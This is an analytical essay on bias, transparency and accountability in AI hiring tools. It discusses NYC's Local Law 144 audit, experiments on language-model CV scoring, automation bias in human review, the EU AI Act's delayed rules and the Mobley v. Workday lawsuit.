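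In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Part of the gap arose because the department had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post their audits, according to a summary of the Comptroller's findings reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

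Enforcement of Local Law 144 may improve. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. The law firm WilmerHale expects the department to enforce more aggressively in general (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026). But the department will still need a way to find employers who don't disclose that they use hiring tools.

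### Recent experiments

Most of the tools that Broecke reviewed were trained on employers' own records. Recruiters can now ask a general-purpose language model, whose biases may differ, to score CVs. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and Tai summarise their experiment with about 361,000 fictitious CVs. They assigned experience, education and skills at random and chose names that signalled the candidate's sex and race. Five language models then scored each CV out of 100.

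All five models gave women higher scores than otherwise identical men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If employers advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants, a Black man's chance of advancing would fall by 1.4 percentage points and a Black woman's would rise by 1.7.

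Such a tool would easily satisfy the four-fifths rule. If 35% of white men advanced, so would 33.6% of Black men and 36.7% of Black women, and the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest would be about 0.92. Yet the experiment shows that the model gave men lower scores for having names that sounded Black. An audit that looked only at race would also miss most of the problem, because the higher scores of Black women would largely cancel out the lower scores of Black men.

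These models are now out of date, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the preference for women shows that AI does not always simply repeat old prejudices. An and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcompensated for some biases while introducing others. If so, the bias came from the developers' choices, a source Broecke had listed, but in this case they were trying to make the models fairer.

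He also suggested that humans and AI together might reduce bias more than either could alone. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, tested this on 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates, and the recruiter could either look through them before searching the CV database or skip them. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were chosen by the rate for men, so that 1 would mean equal treatment of the two groups in the database:

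| How candidates were chosen | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiter alone | 0.813 |
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiter and AI together | 0.854 |

When recruiters used the recommendations, the candidates they picked from the AI's list had a ratio of 0.791, while those they found afterwards in their own searches had a ratio of 0.876. Most of the advantage therefore came from what the recruiters did after seeing the list, though Kaya and Bogers could not establish why. They also found that contacting a more balanced set of candidates did not lead to fewer positive replies, which suggests that the recruiters lost little by being fairer.

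The results support Broecke, but the study was not a randomised experiment. Recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, and may have done so for vacancies where women were easier to find. The ratios also compare candidates with everyone in the database rather than with people qualified for each job, so some of the gap could reflect the kinds of jobs on offer. One of the authors works for Jobindex. By contrast, Wilson and colleagues, whom Kaya and Bogers cite, found evidence that biased recommendations from a language model can change people's hiring decisions. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and sex from its recruiters, so its results are a poor guide to firms where recruiters can see all three.

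## Transparency, human review and accountability

An applicant who suspects that a hiring tool is biased needs to know that software assessed her, find out why it ranked her low, and hold someone responsible for the result. The OECD AI Principles treat these needs separately. Transparency means telling people that an organisation is using AI, how developers built the system and how it works. Explainability means that people affected by an AI outcome can understand how the system reached it, so that they can challenge it. Accountability means that it is clear who must answer to whom when an AI system causes harm.

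A firm can be transparent about its software and still fail on explainability and accountability. Suppose Maria applies to run a warehouse. The firm's website tells applicants that software will rank them on work history and skills, and that the developer trained it on the records of past employees. So far the firm has been transparent. The software ranks Maria 212th out of 300, and she is rejected. When she asks why, the recruiter can see her score but not what lowered it, so the firm has failed on explainability. Maria suspects that the software marked her down for the two years she spent caring for her father. The firm refers her to the developer, which replies that its customers make all the hiring decisions. Accountability has failed too, because neither company will take responsibility for the rejection.

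Broecke writes that employers do not always tell job candidates that they use AI, and that candidates who do know may not understand what it is assessing, for example when a screening test takes the form of a game. In a British survey cited by the OECD, only 17% of adults said they could often or always tell when they were using AI. Some American states have passed disclosure laws. Illinois passed one in 2019 that requires employers to tell candidates before a video interview that AI will assess them, how it works and what it looks at.

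### Is transparency a red herring?

Broecke cites researchers who question the demand for transparency. Zerilli and colleagues argue that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, since human decisions are opaque too. Ananny and Crawford believe that transparency alone will not make AI systems accountable.

Broecke reports the first argument without judging it. He takes the second more seriously because it concerns whether existing laws still work. If recruiters can use algorithms to evade legal responsibility, he writes, governments may need to review those laws. He accepts that disclosure is not enough, but he still values transparency as a way to uncover discrimination that applicants could not detect themselves.

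Zerilli and colleagues are right that recruiters are opaque. A recruiter who rejects someone on a hunch can easily think of a respectable reason afterwards. But this is at least as good a reason to demand more transparency from recruiters as to demand less from software. A recruiter's hunches also affect only the people she deals with, while an unexplained fault in a popular tool can affect applicants to hundreds of firms.

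Some systems may be impossible to explain fully. The OECD notes that explainability can also conflict with accuracy or privacy, and that trade secrets limit what developers will disclose. One partial solution is to approximate the complex algorithm with a simpler one that is easier to explain. Maria might learn from it that the gap in her employment lowered her ranking by 90 places. She could then dispute that reason, although an approximation that works well on average can be wrong in her case.

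### The human in the loop

Many laws and codes of practice rely on a human in the loop, a person who checks an automated recommendation before it takes effect. Employers like the idea, and Broecke cites evidence that applicants feel better about automated decisions when people remain in control.

Drawing on Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards, Broecke notes that few hiring or firing decisions seem to happen without any human involvement, but that this involvement can mean very little. When critics accused Amazon of automatically firing more than 10% of its employees for low productivity, the company answered that supervisors could always override the process, but Broecke points out that this doesn't show they ever did.

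Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for contrary information. They may follow a bad recommendation (an error of commission), for example by rejecting a strong candidate because the software ranked her low. They may also overlook a problem that the software missed (an error of omission), such as a fake degree they might have spotted if they had read the CVs themselves.

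A tool that makes these errors may still be worth using. Broecke argues that it should be judged by the net change in errors once an organisation adopts it. In an invented example, recruiters working alone misjudge 150 of 1,000 applicants, and a tool working alone misjudges 100. A reviewer then corrects 20 of the tool's errors but overturns 30 of its correct results, which leaves 100 − 20 + 30 = 110 errors.

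The firm still gains from the tool, because it makes 110 mistakes instead of 150, which is 40 fewer. But the reviewer makes the tool's results slightly worse, so the firm would make the fewest mistakes by using the tool without her. Automation bias could explain some of the 80 tool errors she let through, but not the other 30 mistakes, which she caused by distrusting the tool when it was right. Telling her to be more sceptical of the tool might therefore reduce the first kind of mistake and increase the second.

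There are also reasons besides accuracy to want a person involved. Maria might want someone to hear about her father, and the total number of errors doesn't show whether most of them affect carers or women.

Broecke also cites an experiment in which people without an automated aid did better than people using an imperfect one. He states the finding as if it applied to every imperfect aid, but it must depend on how imperfect the aid is.

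### Making reviewers more careful

People rely too much on automated advice when they are overloaded, short of time or facing a complex task. Two remedies are to reduce their workload and to make them personally responsible for their decisions. Broecke asks whether that responsibility should lie with the person using the tool or with those with power, such as executives and developers. It would be harsh to blame a junior recruiter for missing an error if her manager gave her 400 rankings to approve in an afternoon.

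Automation bias also tends to be weaker when the software shows how uncertain its output is, or gives information rather than a recommendation. One of Broecke's interviewees complained that tools assign candidates numeric scores with no margin of error, which makes the assessment look more precise than it is. A recruiter who sees scores of 74 and 71 will probably prefer the first candidate, but she might read both CVs if she saw that either score could be off by ten points.

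Recruiters can also form their own view before they see the ranking. Broecke cites a study in which recruiters were more satisfied with their decisions when they worked in this order, although this does not mean their decisions were more accurate. Some people would go further and reverse the roles, so that recruiters choose the candidates and AI audits their choices.

The evidence on training is mixed. Some studies found that people became less complacent after they had seen the software fail or learned how it reaches its results, but another found that training was only partly effective. Having people work in teams made no significant difference.

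The remedies that change the recruiter's job most are expensive. A firm buys screening software so that nobody has to read a thousand CVs, and it saves very little if recruiters must judge every applicant first. Showing a margin of error costs much less, so a firm that won't do even that is probably not serious about human review.

### The right to an explanation and to contest a decision

If reviewers can't be relied on to catch mistakes, the people affected need a way to challenge those mistakes. Broecke suggests that a right to an explanation and a right to contest an automated decision would help hold employers accountable and discourage rubber-stamping.

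The GDPR gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Britain's data protection regulator uses online recruitment without human intervention as a standard example of such a decision. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues therefore think an applicant could refuse a fully automated hiring tool and ask for a human decision.

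The word "solely" weakens this protection. If a recruiter spends four seconds approving each rejection, the employer can argue that a person made the decision. The EU AI Act goes further because its Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, even when a human is involved, according to *EU AI Act Article 86* by the compliance guide Agent Liability EU. The employer must provide the explanation, and the developer must supply the information needed to write it. This seems to conflict with the OECD's remark in March 2024 that the AI Act did not mention explainability.

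An explanation won't help Maria much if nobody is willing to change the result. If the same overworked recruiter handles her complaint, they may just approve the result again without properly reviewing it. Karamanli (2026), in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, presented the Council of Europe committee's draft resolution, which asks for an explanation, "qualified human intervention" and an effective legal remedy. The resolution would also prohibit hiring, pay or dismissal decisions made by software alone if they seriously harm someone.

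All these rights depend on applicants using them. Broecke recognises that people will struggle to challenge a decision if they don't know AI was involved, which is another reason to keep asking for disclosure.

### Developer or employer?

It is uncertain who is to blame when a tool that keeps learning causes harm, and developers deal with this in opposite ways. Broecke quotes HireVue's service agreement, which describes the company as "solely a technology platform provider" and makes the buyer responsible for complying with employment law. Manish Raghavan told a workshop in 2022 that other developers were accepting legal liability for discrimination to sell their products.

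A developer's promise to pay if a job applicant wins a discrimination claim reassures the employer but does little for the applicant. It settles which company pays, but she still has to find out that a tool rejected her and prove that it discriminated.

Broecke also suggests regulating what developers tell their customers. Developers rarely disclose whether or how they have validated their models, so an employer may not know what it is buying. HireVue announced that it would stop analysing facial expressions after a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that the company's marketing was deceptive. The advantage of challenging a developer's marketing is that no rejected applicant has to prove why she lost a particular job.

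### European law

The AI Act, still a proposal when Broecke wrote, placed most of the responsibility on developers. They would have to put their systems through an assessment before selling them, monitor them afterwards and report serious incidents. Employers would mainly have to follow the instructions, use relevant data, monitor the system and report faults. An employer who substantially modified a tool would take on the developer's duties. Broecke considered the employer's ordinary duties limited and "very vague", but noted that the GDPR already imposed others.

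The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and classed many uses of AI in employment as high-risk. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

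The delay may last longer for some tools. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market in December 2027 falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that. A private employer could buy a screening tool in November 2027 and use it for years outside these rules. It is unclear whether a tool that keeps learning from recruiters' clicks has changed significantly in design. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include those of public employment services, must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

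The timing of Article 86, the right to an explanation, is also awkward. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendment keeps the Act's general start date of August 2026. The amendment does not single out this right for postponement, but the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring tools as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An employer could argue that it owes nobody an explanation before then.

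The amendment also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Employers must now support their workers' understanding of AI but need not ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. European trade unions objected that this weakened one of the Act's few references to the workplace, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that employers who use high-risk systems will still face more specific training and competence requirements. Because the evidence on training is mixed, the postponement probably matters more to applicants than the relaxed duty does.

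Platform workers, such as couriers and drivers who get their jobs through an app, have stronger rights on paper than warehouse workers who also take orders from an algorithm. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires platforms to disclose and explain automated monitoring and decisions, and to involve a human in significant decisions. Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper (2026), in *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market*, recommend extending the directive's transparency and consultation rules to all sectors. The European Parliament has asked for a new law on AI and algorithmic management at work, but in March 2026 the European Commission's plans for a Quality Jobs Act focused mostly on enforcing existing protections.

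### Mobley v. Workday

Broecke found that the US debate was about whether employers were liable for discriminatory tools and rarely mentioned developers. That changed soon after his paper came out. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, sued the software company Workday. According to Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, he had applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used Workday's screening platform, all of which rejected him, often within minutes.

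Mobley sued Workday, not the employers. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing supported the claim that it recruited candidates. But it found that Workday could plausibly be the employers' agent, because the employers had given it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). The EEOC supported this theory, and the court has since allowed older applicants to pursue their age claims together. In mid-2026, Judge Rita Lin largely refused to dismiss Mobley's amended claims (Fellows, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, 2026).

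Workday denies the claims and says its tools do not make hiring decisions. The rulings allow the case to proceed but do not establish that the software discriminated.

The case shows why it matters whether people actually review the software's decisions. According to SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, the court gave weight to Mobley's allegation that the software made decisions without meaningful human oversight. Workday looks more like the employers' agent if recruiters accepted the software's rejections without reading the applications, and more like a supplier if they read them and decided for themselves. A developer therefore has a good reason to require human review in its contracts, whether or not the reviewer ever disagrees with the software.

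Even if Mobley wins, employers may still be liable, because courts could hold both the employer and the software vendor responsible. That would help applicants, who usually can't tell which one caused the problem.

### Whether voluntary principles are enough

In 2024 the OECD listed measures that governments might consider. It suggested requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and reviewing privacy and intellectual property laws that limit transparency. Under its explainability measures, developers would provide documentation and explanatory tools, and workers or their representatives could ask to see the results. Its accountability measures included audits, ethics officers, human oversight with clear responsibilities, a right to contest automated decisions, and guidance for employers.

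The proposals on explainability are the most useful because they address the gap between the developer and the firm that uses its system. Maria's recruiter could not explain her score because the developer had not given the firm the means to do so, and an ethics officer could not have explained it either.

The OECD's *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market* (2026) reviewed government measures in the G7, the EU and parts of Latin America, and found that measures on privacy, transparency and accountability were still emerging.

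Unions think recommendations are not enough. The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which represents them at the OECD, welcomed the OECD AI Principles in 2019, but by February 2025 it was calling for strong regulation and full collective bargaining rights. TUAC points out in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) that 28% of the managers in the OECD's survey found accountability for algorithmic decisions unclear. It adds that 63% of firms claimed to consult workers but mainly consulted managers.

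TUAC also cites evidence from Nordic countries that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. This evidence supports its case for bargaining rights better than its case for AI regulation in general, though bargaining would do little for job applicants.

The American employers' association ASE has objected to courts expanding liability. One of the 2026 rulings in the Mobley case let claims proceed under California's discrimination law. ASE says the reasoning may be a stretch, because a California developer could be liable for outcomes nationwide, even where the employer is not subject to Californian law. It also fears retroactive liability under the state's new AI law, which it wants overturned. The ruling allowed a disability claim based on indirect signs such as gaps in employment, and ASE warns that other familiar screening criteria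 may carry legal risk.

The complaint about retroactive liability is fair, since a firm that chose a tool in 2021 could not have followed a rule written later. But it concerns when and how governments make rules, and doesn't show that voluntary principles work. It is still fair to expect an employer to know whether its software rejects people for having been ill.

Voluntary principles may be enough to get a well-meaning firm to put a notice on its website, but TUAC is right that they are a poor basis for accountability, which matters most when a company would rather not answer. Employers also have a point. EU lawmakers passed binding rules before the standards and authorities needed to apply them were ready, and applicants will now wait until at least December 2027 for most of the protection.
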